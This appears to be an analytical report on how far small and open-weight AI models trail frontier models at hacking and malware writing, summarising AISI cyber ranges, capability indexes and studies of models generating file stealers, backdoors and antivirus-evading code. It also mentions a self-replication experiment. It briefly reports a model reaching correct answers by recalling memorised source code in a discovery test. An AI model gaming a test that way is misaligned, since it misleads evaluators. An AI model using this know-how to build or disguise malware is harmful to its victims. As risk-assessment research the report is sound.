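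Qwen4-35B-A3B scores 25 on the current Intelligence Index at its highest reasoning setting, the best result for any model with fewer than 150 billion parameters. Qwen3.8 27B scores five points lower. When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced this version of the index in October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Even at its lowest effort setting, Opus 5.5 scored 35, ten points more than Qwen4-35B-A3B's best score.

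This 33-point gap can't yet be expressed in months, because that would require scores for older frontier models on the same version of the index. Scores from earlier versions aren't comparable. In the summer, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gave that model 52 points on an older version and ranked it first among 135 small open-weight models. The model now scores about 20 because the tests are different.

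If the ten-month lag from February still applied, the best local model of December 2026 would be about level with the frontier models of February 2026. That was two months before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made large jumps in hacking ability. This is a guess based on one model and a general index, and the lag on security tests could be quite different.

### Open-weight models of any size

The much shorter lags reported in the news describe the largest open-weight models. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model of any size had trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points, since January 2023. The gap varied a lot. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model for a while in 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

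In May 2026 Epoch AI put open-weight models' average lag behind the frontier for the year so far at four months, or 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the frontier was not significantly ahead of that model's score. This method is generous to open-weight models, because a model can score slightly lower and still count as having caught up if the gap is within the margin of error. If the open-weight model has to score strictly higher, the average lag rises to six months.

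The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because Epoch AI changed its method between the two analyses and the 90% interval for the earlier estimate ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The stricter figure of six months is the one to compare with the ten months or more for Qwen 3.5 Flash, since both use the scores as they stand. The comparison suggests that being small enough for a home computer added at least four months to the lag in early 2026.

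In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) made a similar calculation using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models on the same scale over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December. Earlier flagship models were in the same range, including Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 at 130. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which at four bits per parameter would take about 550 GB of memory, more than the largest Mac Studio has.

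A model's lag is close to its shortest on the day it is released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, but its lag had grown from 64 days to 93 because time had passed. Epoch AI's daily average includes these waits between releases, so it tends to be longer than a list of release-day lags. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* had predicted that an open model would reach the frontier that day, when Raschka measured the 93-day lag.

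### Public and private tests

The lag also depends on whether a benchmark is public or private. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and a developer can keep adjusting the model until its score improves. The organisers of a private benchmark withhold the questions or answers.

A 2026 analysis measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones on 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public. For each benchmark, the researchers set a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. This gave about 110 measurements. The lag was roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. On both, it was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and it has grown since.

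In October, Artificial Analysis moved 60% of its Intelligence Index to tests with private questions or held-out answers, and the best open-weight model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12. In programming, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a command-line test whose earlier versions are public. But on FrontierCode 2.0, which has private tasks from real software projects, the best open-weight model scored 28% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46%.

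Secrecy can't explain all of this, because the new index is also harder. Artificial Analysis had already dropped GPQA Diamond in September, saying the best models had nearly reached its ceiling. A harder test reveals gaps between models that the old one could no longer show.

*Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) gives an economic reason why open-weight models do best on familiar tests. The leading American companies pay very high prices for new training tasks and data, and their followers, many of them Chinese, buy the same material later at a steep discount. The followers can therefore keep up on work the industry has been training for, such as coding, but they fall behind when the frontier companies move to something new. Lambert suspects that the Chinese developers also focus slightly more on benchmarks, but considers their models genuinely strong.

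All these comparisons used mostly large models. If small models also lag about four months more on private tests, the 7.4-month lag that Epoch AI found on GPQA Diamond becomes about 11 months. If their lag nearly doubles, as it did for open-weight models in general, it becomes about 13. Heavier tuning of small models could push the true figure higher. The lag on private tests is probably the better guide for malware, because a victim's network is not in any model's training data.

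Evidence about how small models perform outside benchmarks is mostly anecdotal. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, describes using Qwen models with 27 and 35 billion parameters in a small software business, on a workstation card that paid for itself within three months. Ellis still doesn't trust the models to work unsupervised, because they get stuck in endless loops and make things up, especially when compressed to fit a consumer card. An attacker who checks every step could tolerate these faults, but they would be a serious problem for malware that has to act on its own.

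### Unreleased models and faulty hosting

Public scores leave out models that closed laboratories withhold for safety or commercial reasons, so the real frontier can be further ahead than those scores show. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but released it almost four months later. If the announced model was as capable as the released one, Qwen 3.5 Flash was 14 months behind what OpenAI had built and 10 months behind what the public could use.

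The lag behind public models is the right one for judging what a local model adds to attackers' options, because most attackers can't use unreleased models. A defender with early access to an unreleased model has more time to prepare than that lag suggests.

Hosting can distort the comparison in the other direction, by lowering open-weight models' scores. Organisers of private benchmarks often avoid sending their questions to a Chinese developer's own service, and instead rent the open-weight model from another company that promises not to keep the data. If that company has set up the model badly, the score drops, perhaps by too little for the testers to notice. Closed models run on their developers' own systems or those of chosen partners, so this problem mostly affects open-weight models, especially on private tests. It could explain part of the difference between the private and public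 lags, though nobody has established how much.

The published score may instead overstate the performance a home user would get. Qwen 3.5 Flash's ECI score comes from Alibaba's hosted service, so any performance lost by compressing the model to fit a gaming card would add to the ten-month gap.

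## How far open-weight models trail on offensive security tests

In 2026, several groups measured how far open-weight models trail frontier models on hacking tests, and most of their estimates fall between four and seven months. These estimates are all for the strongest open-weight models, which have hundreds of billions of parameters and don't fit on a gaming graphics card. Models small enough for a home computer have only scattered scores, so any estimate of their lag on security is partly guesswork.

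### The AI Security Institute's comparison

In July 2026 AISI published tests of GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters) and DeepSeek V4-Pro (1.6 trillion), two open-weight models that had looked like candidates for the best at hacking when they came out.

The first part used 70 narrow tasks. Each one tests a specific skill, such as exploiting a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking weak cryptography. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would typically need:

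| Level | Typical experience | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security knowledge | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The token limit doesn't seem to explain these results, because each open model matched the same closed models when AISI allowed 50 million tokens per task on its full set of 96 tasks. The comparison is weakest at the top level, which has only eight tasks.

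The second part used a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps in sequence, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled.

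DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was already behind the frontier then. V4-Pro therefore trailed the frontier by more than seven months on long attacks. AISI's headline figure of a four-to-seven-month lag applies to both V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 on the narrow tasks, but only to GLM-5.2 on the range.

In AISI's internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by 6 to 10 months. The gap seems to have narrowed, although two models are weak evidence of a trend. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated what the open-weight models could do, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

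The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also compared costs on narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

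One run with Opus costs about as much as 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but the extra runs would help an attacker little if DeepSeek stalled at the same step every time.

### Why the gap is wider on long attacks

AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. It also can't tell from the results whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it can't keep a long plan going.

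A small difference in reliability at each step becomes a large one over a long attack. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time and can't retry would complete all 32 steps in 52% of its runs. At 95% per step, it would complete them in only 19%. The difference between 98% and 95% would be hard to notice on a single task. Real models can retry a failed step, so the true effect is smaller. If a model can't get past step 12, the test also can't show whether it could do the remaining 20.

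Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, found evidence in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) that the model's main problem was persistence. The company hosted GLM-5.2 itself and gave it short technical tasks, attack scenarios with many stages, and open-ended research on real software. The model did best on the short tasks, including three that required several steps of exploitation and a change of approach after a failure. It often got through the early stages of the attack scenarios but completed none of them, and it solved none of the research problems.

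GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all did better than GLM-5.2 on the scenarios, though Irregular rates its technical depth on short tasks as comparable to theirs. Irregular concluded that GLM-5.2's individual techniques were about as sophisticated as those of the other models, and that it trailed mainly in carrying an attack through a long series of dependent steps.

That gap began to close within two months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that it uses the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2. Z.ai changed the training by letting the model practise security tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Irregular then ran GLM-5.3 on 13 of its multi-stage scenarios, and the model completed three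 of them at least once. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen closed models make the same kind of progress starting with GPT-5.2, released eight months before GLM-5.3.

GLM-5.3 improved without getting bigger, which matters for local models. If training fixed much of its trouble with long attacks, a developer could train a small model the same way. Nobody has shown that a 30-billion-parameter model would gain as much.

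Another finding from Irregular suggests that size still helps. The company planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had made some use of the original code, reproduced from memory. Pogorelec notes that this can undermine a test meant to measure discovery, since a model that remembers the original can spot what has changed. A small model can store much less code, so it would get less of this help, both in tests and against real open-source software.

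### Combining the tests into one index

A single benchmark can misrepresent the gap. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can trigger known flaws in real software. Axios reported that this beat Claude Fable 5, a closed model from Anthropic. But Epoch AI suspects that the best models have essentially reached CyberGym's ceiling, in which case the benchmark can't measure how far ahead the frontier is.

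Epoch AI therefore built a security version of its Capabilities Index, the Cyber ECI. The index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can build exploits, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The general method gives each benchmark a difficulty and each model an ability, using the values that best fit all the known scores. This lets researchers compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks, provided enough other models' scores link those benchmarks.

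Some scores need adjusting first. ExploitGym, for example, contains 898 real flaws, and the model must use each one to run code of its choice. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is possible for only 60 to 70% of the flaws, so Epoch AI treats 65% as a perfect score. Only one of the benchmarks is explicitly about defence.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give these scores from October:

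| Model | Type | Date in 2026 | Cyber ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | March | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight, about 700 billion parameters | August | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | April | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Closed | By October | 171 |

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI) estimates that GLM-5.3 matches the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. AISI found a lag of four months on narrow tasks, and most of the difference comes from how the two groups count. AISI measured from one release to another, while Epoch AI counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 was two months old. Mythos Preview, the first model in the table to outscore GLM-5.3, was released to selected organisations on 7 April. GLM-5.3 was announced just over four months later.

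Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, at the end of September, that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete exploits on its own. They say Mythos Preview was the first model to do this, five months earlier. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in how people see the risks of open models, but its dates fit Epoch AI's scores.

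All these estimates share data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. When Epoch AI introduced the Cyber ECI in June, it included AISI's narrow tasks and ranges, as well as Irregular's scenarios. Many of the other scores came from developers' own reports on their models. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some models' scores rest on only a few tests. A three-point error would be enough to put GLM-5.3 level with GPT-5.4 or above GPT-5.5.

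### Measuring hacking ability in hours

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, compared models on 291 security tasks and worked with ten professional security experts. It measured each model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both frontier models in early 2026, had a horizon of about three hours when given two million tokens per task. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the frontier's horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months since 2024. Open-weight models were 5.7 months behind. A summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, identifies the open-weight model as GLM-5, a predecessor of GLM-5.2 that is also far too large for a gaming card.

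Since the lag was the same as the doubling time, GLM-5 should have had about half the frontier's horizon, or an hour and a half. An open-weight model could do many of the same short jobs as a frontier model, but it would start to fail on jobs half as long as those where the frontier model does.

GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the researchers gave it ten million tokens instead of two million. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress. Some of the gain may be luck, because the researchers gave the model a second attempt at only the tasks it had failed.

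If small models benefited as much, a user willing to wait longer could make up for most of a year's lag. But the result comes from a frontier model, and a weaker one might gain less.

The horizon lengths are rough estimates. In a forerunner of this study, published in June 2025, Peters found a horizon of six minutes for the best models, with a doubling time of roughly five months. Going from six minutes to three hours takes five doublings, but there was time for only one or two between the studies. Most of the difference must therefore come from how the studies measured the horizon. Peters gave each model a single attempt and relied heavily on AI to estimate how long the tasks would take a person. The two studies' results are much closer on the speed of progress than on the length of the horizon.

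### How the frontier moved in 2026

All these lags are measured against a frontier that didn't advance steadily. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the best Cyber ECI scores since early 2025 and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line in April 2026, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Several tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners, which is partly why some people had concluded that the two models were equally good.

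The improvement was clearest in building exploits and carrying out long attacks. On Cooling Tower, another of AISI's ranges, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten runs, which no other model had done at the time. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview had improved as much at finding flaws.

Open-weight models remained well behind on exploits through the early summer. CAISI gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 a score of 32 on the benchmark of flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, clearly above GLM-5.2's 21.4 but little more than half of Mythos Preview's 57.2.

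In July AISI warned that its measured lag did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the April jumps, but by December they had. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security than the old ones. Mythos 5 came out in June and was modestly better than Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in October, and its weights became public in early November, so the lag was between four and five months. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same, while the capability available to anyone had risen.

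Frontier models had meanwhile improved again. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest range, a simulated company network that was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that OpenAI's two closed Astra models had taken over the network in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

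The conditions favoured the models because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even so, the best open-weight model matched the frontier models of June but remained far behind those of December, which makes this a fixed-level match but not a same-date match.

The top Cyber ECI score rose from GPT-5.4's 157 in March to 171 in October, which left GLM-5.3 trailing the leaders by 11 points.

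The measured lags and the sizes of the models are:

| Test | Open-weight model | Total parameters | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 4 months |
| 70 narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 5 months |
| The Last Ones, 32 steps | GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | Almost 7 months |
| The Last Ones, 32 steps | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | More than 7 months |
| Time horizon | GLM-5 | Hundreds of billions | 5.7 months |
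| Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 | About 700 billion | 4 months at its announcement, 6 to 7 by October |
| Three newer ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | More than 150 billion | 4 to 5 months |

The parameter count given for Kimi K3.1 Pro is a lower limit. The model outscores Qwen4-35B-A3B, which Artificial Analysis ranks first among models with fewer than 150 billion parameters, so it must have at least 150 billion.

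### Scores for models near home-computer size

The most thorough security study of a model that runs on a home machine is *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, August 2025). Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b (117 billion parameters), its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a skilled, well-funded attacker could make it. They trained the model further on hacking puzzles and compared it with o3, OpenAI's strongest comparable closed model at the time.

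Both the original and the specially trained version of the model scored below o3 on every security test. The extra training raised the score on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error. Other ways of improving the model's performance added at most four percentage points. No model, including o3, completed an attack without hints on any of the five simulated networks, four of which were easy.

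The researchers also estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. Wallace and colleagues point out that a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when searching downloaded source code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports OpenAI's conclusion that even the specially trained version fell short of "High" cyber capability, the company's threshold for a significant increase in the risk of severe harm. OpenAI was judging its own product, and its researchers acknowledged that their training set was small, that it contained no newly discovered real-world flaws, and that a better harness might have improved the scores.

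o3 had come out in April 2025, so gpt-oss-120b was at least three and a half months behind when it appeared, though the study doesn't show how much further. The researchers concentrated on the larger of the two gpt-oss models, so they give no comparable scores for gpt-oss-20b, the one that fits on a gaming graphics card.

The reasons for the failures are more useful today than the scores. Most had little to do with security, such as misjudging time limits, handling tools badly, or dropping a promising approach too early. Developers have since worked hard on these weaknesses because they also hurt ordinary programming work. A small model could therefore get better at hacking without anyone training it to hack.

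Air and colleagues' self-replication experiment suggests that small models have improved a good deal since then, although it covers only one task. Qwen3.6-27B did better than GPT-5 (August 2025) but much worse than Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

There are very few other results to compare. AISI chose models that might lead the open-weight field, and Irregular tested the GLM models for much the same reason. That choice makes sense for a government or company that wants to know about the most dangerous model anyone could download, but it means the best model that someone could run on a gaming card has not been tested on the same tasks.

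### The extra lag from being small

General benchmarks offer a way to estimate the missing number. On these benchmarks in early 2026, open-weight models small enough for a home computer seemed to trail the frontier by at least four months more than larger ones did. In Epoch AI's 2025 studies, open-weight models of any size lagged by three months and those that run on a gaming card lagged by 6 to 12, which suggests a similar extra lag of three to nine months.

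The leading open-weight models have been measured at four to seven months behind the frontier. If small size adds another four to nine months on security tests, as it does elsewhere, local models would trail by 8 to 16 months. At the midpoint of a year, the best local model of December 2026 would be roughly as good at hacking as the frontier models of December 2025, when GPT-5.2 was new. The full range puts the matching frontier models between August 2025, when GPT-5 was released, and early April 2026, just before Mythos Preview.

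This estimate is weak because it adds together lags from different tests and years, and the assumption about size could be wrong in either direction. Small models may fall further behind on security than on general benchmarks because their mistakes add up over a long attack and they remember less code. Compression could weaken them slightly more. But GLM-5.3 improved a lot without adding parameters, and a developer who trained a small model specifically for security might recover much of the loss.

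Local models very likely trail the leading open-weight models at hacking, but the estimate of how many months they trail by could easily be off by half a year. The gap could be measured by running a current model such as Qwen3.8 27B, compressed as a home user would run it, on AISI's 70 tasks.

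## Tests of models writing malicious code

Most hacking tests measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in other people's software. A smaller number of studies test whether models can write working malicious programs. Most of the open-weight models in these studies have fewer than 10 billion parameters, which makes them smaller than the best models a home computer can run. Few of the studies include a frontier model for comparison.

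### A frontier model and seven very small ones

Antivirus products recognise known malware partly by its code, so an attacker benefits if the code differs in every copy. In *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (May 2026), Hortea, Varlese and colleagues measured how much malware varies when a model writes the same program many times. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write a program that steals files, in four stages: finding the files, encrypting them, sending them out, and joining the other three parts. Automated tests checked each stage in a sealed-off environment. The last test compared the files that arrived with the originals, byte by byte.

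Opus produced 200 programs that passed. It wrote 100 from a plain description and 100 with instructions to differ from its earlier versions. In the plain set, 79 programs passed every stage on the first try. A validated program cost $0.41 in the plain set and $0.73 in the varied one, assuming the provider's discount for repeated input, or $0.44 and $1.16 without it. These figures cover only the calls that wrote code and exclude the calls that wrote the tests, more than three per program.

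The variety was less useful to an attacker than it looked, because the code joining the stages hardly changed, so a single detection rule could recognise every program in a set.

The researchers then gave only the file-finding stage to seven open-weight models of 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters, which made 19,771 attempts. The five smallest never succeeded. A model with 0.5 billion parameters succeeded in 0.5% of its attempts, and the largest, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, succeeded in about 5% (126 of 2,480).

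Oddly, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored higher than Opus on variation, which was measured in two ways. Structural distance is the number of edits needed to turn one program's structure into another's, relative to the size of the larger program. Semantic distance is a separate AI model's estimate of how much two programs differ in what they do. On both scales, 0 means identical.

| Model, file-finding stage | Average structural distance | Average semantic distance |
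|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, plain description | 0.35 | 0.065 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, told to vary | 0.38 | 0.076 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.45 | 0.416 |

An attacker wants programs that look different but do the same thing, which means a high score on the first measure and a low score on the second. Opus came close to this. The small model's programs differed in both respects because they contained stray sentences, calls to functions that don't exist and blocks of code with no end. Neither measure separates clever rewrites from mistakes, and random typing would score high on both. Hortea and colleagues therefore attribute the small model's scores to instability. Their description of the code as broken is hard to reconcile with their count of 126 working programs, so some of those may have passed the tests without being sound.

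The paper concludes that frontier models "remain essential" for this kind of work. Its experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that models of up to 1.5 billion parameters are not good enough. The experiment included no models between those and Opus, and a local model such as Qwen3.6-27B has 18 times as many parameters as the largest of the seven small models.

### How much the person asking contributes

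In October, some of the same researchers published a second study of the same seven models, *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (Hortea, Romano and colleagues, 2026). Each model had to write a program that lists the files on a computer and a backdoor, which lets an intruder back in later. The models wrote each one in Python, which is very common in training data, and in Lua, which is much rarer. A program succeeded if it passed checks on its form and then ran correctly in a sandbox. Each model wrote ten programs per request, and the researchers repeated the whole experiment ten times.

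The results for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B depended heavily on the request. The table gives the chance that at least one of five programs worked.

| Task | Plain request | Request with the steps spelled out | Steps and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| List files, Python | 72% | 99.8% | 100% |
| List files, Lua | 30% | 91% | 100% |
| Backdoor, Python | 5% | 43% | 100% |
| Backdoor, Lua | 0% | 90% | 99% |

Some of these figures are unstable. The 43%, for example, has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points across the ten repeats.

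When the request lists every step, a person has already done the planning and the model only has to turn the steps into code. That would save time for someone who knows how the malware should work. It would help a beginner much less, because a beginner would have to make the plain request, which worked on 1% of single attempts at the Python backdoor.

Very small models could not use extra help. The 0.5-billion-parameter model's success rate at listing files in Python fell from 81% to 20% when the request spelled out the steps. Letting models see their error messages and try again helped the 1.5-billion-parameter model far more than the smaller ones.

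Even the largest model's success rate at listing files in Python fell from 72% to zero when the researchers restricted which standard software libraries it could use. Real target systems often have restrictions too, and a model that depends on the most familiar solution will struggle with them.

### Models of 1 to 9 billion parameters

Saha and Shukla (2025), in *MalGEN*, tested eight coding models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. They wrote 120 descriptions of what an attacker might want, each involving several stages, and had every model attempt each one for Windows and for Linux. Of the 1,920 attempts, 977 (51%) produced a runnable program, which counted as a success whether or not the program achieved the attacker's aim.

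The harness made a large difference. The success rate averaged 30% when a single model did the whole job in one go, and every model improved with the fuller harness. The number of parameters was a poor guide to success. DeepSeek's models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters succeeded 52% and 53% of the time, while two models with 7 billion, CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, succeeded 35% and 81% of the time.

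About two-thirds of the 943 failures came from malformed code, missing libraries or parts that did not fit together. These were ordinary programming faults, as were most of gpt-oss-120b's failures on hacking tests.

*Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (2025), a survey, describes an older experiment in which OpenAI's closed model GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote four types of malware 100 times each. Of the 400 variants, 211 (53%) compiled into working programs. The small models in MalGEN had a similar success rate at writing programs from a description, which is probably harder than rewriting existing code. However, the two experiments are too different to show that the small models matched GPT-3.5-Turbo.

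*AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues, June 2026) set a stricter standard. PowerShell is a scripting language built into Windows that attackers often use. The researchers collected 817 real malicious scripts and 1,127 one-line commands and paired each with a written description. They used most of these pairs to train four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, because the models had been too inaccurate in early trials without extra training.

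For the test, each model was given descriptions of 236 scripts it had not seen in this training and wrote its own version of each. The researchers ran each version and the original in identical virtual machines and recorded which security rules each one set off. They scored the 212 cases in which the original set off at least one rule. The best model, from DeepSeek, set off exactly the same rules as the original in 48.4% of them. The researchers also measured overlap, the number of rules both scripts set off divided by the number that either did, and this model's median was 84.5%.

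Nearly half of the 236 items were one-line commands, which are much easier to reproduce than a full script, so the success rate for complete malware may be lower. The descriptions also listed each script's steps in order, so a person had already done much of the planning, as in the October study.

The study includes the case of an attacker with little computing power, who uses a cheaper training method and compresses the model to four bits per parameter:

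| Model | Exact match, full precision | Exact match, low-resource version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, 7 billion | 48.4% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7.6 billion | 46.6% | 39.2% |
| Yi-Coder, 9 billion | 41.3% | 40.2% |
| Unnamed model, 7 billion | 30.8% | 32.0% |

The two strongest models lost the most, and only their losses were statistically significant. Because the training method changed along with the precision, the table doesn't show how much of the loss came from compression. It does suggest that a full-precision score can overstate the performance a home user would get.

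Stored at four bits each, 7 billion parameters take up about 3.5 GB of memory, which many laptops can hold. But Pianese and colleagues trained and ran even the low-resource versions on a system with four A100 data-centre GPUs. They measured the quality an attacker with limited resources could expect, but not how long the work would take on cheap hardware.

### One test on a gaming card

*LLMalMorph* (2025) is the closest test to the home-computer case. It ran Codestral-22B, a model with 22 billion parameters, as a 12 GB file on a server with one RTX 3090, an older gaming card. The model rewrote functions in ten existing Windows malware programs, including ransomware and programs that steal passwords and other data, to produce 618 variants. An expert fixed the code that would not compile, so the results reflect both the model's work and the expert's.

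The researchers submitted the variants to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. Fewer engines flagged the variant than the original in 449 cases, or 73%. The drop was usually modest. For three of the more complex programs, the average share of engines that flagged the malware fell by 10 to 12 percentage points, to between 63% and 72%.

Many of the less-detected variants behaved differently from the originals. The researchers compared the order in which each variant and its original called Windows functions, and counted the behaviour as preserved if at least 96% of the original sequence remained. For five of the ten programs, fewer than half of the less-detected variants met this threshold. The share that did ranged from 86% for one short ransomware program to 20% for part of the Conti ransomware, the largest program in the set. Some variants may have escaped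 detection because they no longer did what had made the original recognisable.

A gaming card can therefore run a model that helps an expert disguise existing malware a little. The experiment included no frontier model, so it can't show whether one would have preserved more of the malware's behaviour or needed fewer corrections.

### Code that runs and code that succeeds

A program that passes every test in these studies can still fail in an attack because of the victim's software, settings or security products, or because someone responds to an alert.

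The studies remove most of these obstacles. Pianese and colleagues switched off the test machine's security features so that the malware could run. They gave scripts higher scores for setting off the same alarms as the original, so a quieter script that did the same damage would score worse. In the May study, Hortea and colleagues considered only detection from the code itself, and in October they listed stealth and evasion among the properties they did not measure.

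Low detection rates are also easy to misread. In MalGEN, 45.7% of the finished programs got past every engine on VirusTotal, which relies mainly on recognising known patterns. Engines may miss new code at first, whoever wrote it, because it matches no known pattern. They may also miss a program that does little harm. Saha and Shukla argue, with some evidence, that their programs were truly malicious. They ran the programs in a sandbox and applied seven standard classifiers trained on the behaviour of older malware. The classifiers flagged 63% to 76% of the new programs, compared with 84% to 93% of ordinary malware. Checking the programs' behaviour was therefore more effective than checking their files, but it still missed 24% to 37% of them.

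According to Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender*, Kyle Avery of the security company Outflank spent three months and about $1,500 in 2025 training an open-weight Qwen model solely to write malware that evades Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a commercial security product for businesses. The model's programs evaded Defender completely about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for Anthropic's model and less than 0.5% for DeepSeek's. Outflank's *MCP Beyond the Spec* says the specialised model has 7 billion parameters.

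By these figures, a model small enough for a laptop beat much larger models from the same time at one narrow job. The comparison favours the small model, which was trained for the task, while the larger models were not and may have refused some requests. The small model wrote loaders, small programs that start other malware, so an attacker would still need the rest of the malware. Microsoft can also update its product, so a success rate from 2025 is weak evidence of how well the model would do at the end of 2026.

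Even with an 8% success rate, an attacker who has a copy of the security product could test programs in private and use only one that passed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Uses AI to Build EDR Evasion Tools* (2026) reports that the security company Sophos found an attacker testing partly AI-written code against three companies' products, with people directing the work. Such testing is less reliable when the attacker doesn't know the victim's settings or when human analysts are watching.

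Outflank's loader comes closest to the second tier, tailored tools, though it was far from reliable. Almost everything else in these studies belongs to the first tier. The models listed files, wrote simple backdoors, reproduced known scripts from descriptions and reworked old malware. None of the tasks involved writing a new exploit.

### The missing comparison at 10 to 100 billion parameters

None of these studies gives the same malicious coding task to a frontier model and a general-purpose local model of 10 to 100 billion parameters, partly because some of them excluded closed models. Saha and Shukla did so because closed models often refuse such requests, and Pianese and colleagues did so because the models' terms of use forbid the work, even for research. The one study that tested a frontier model on a complete task compared it only with models far smaller than those a home computer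 can run.

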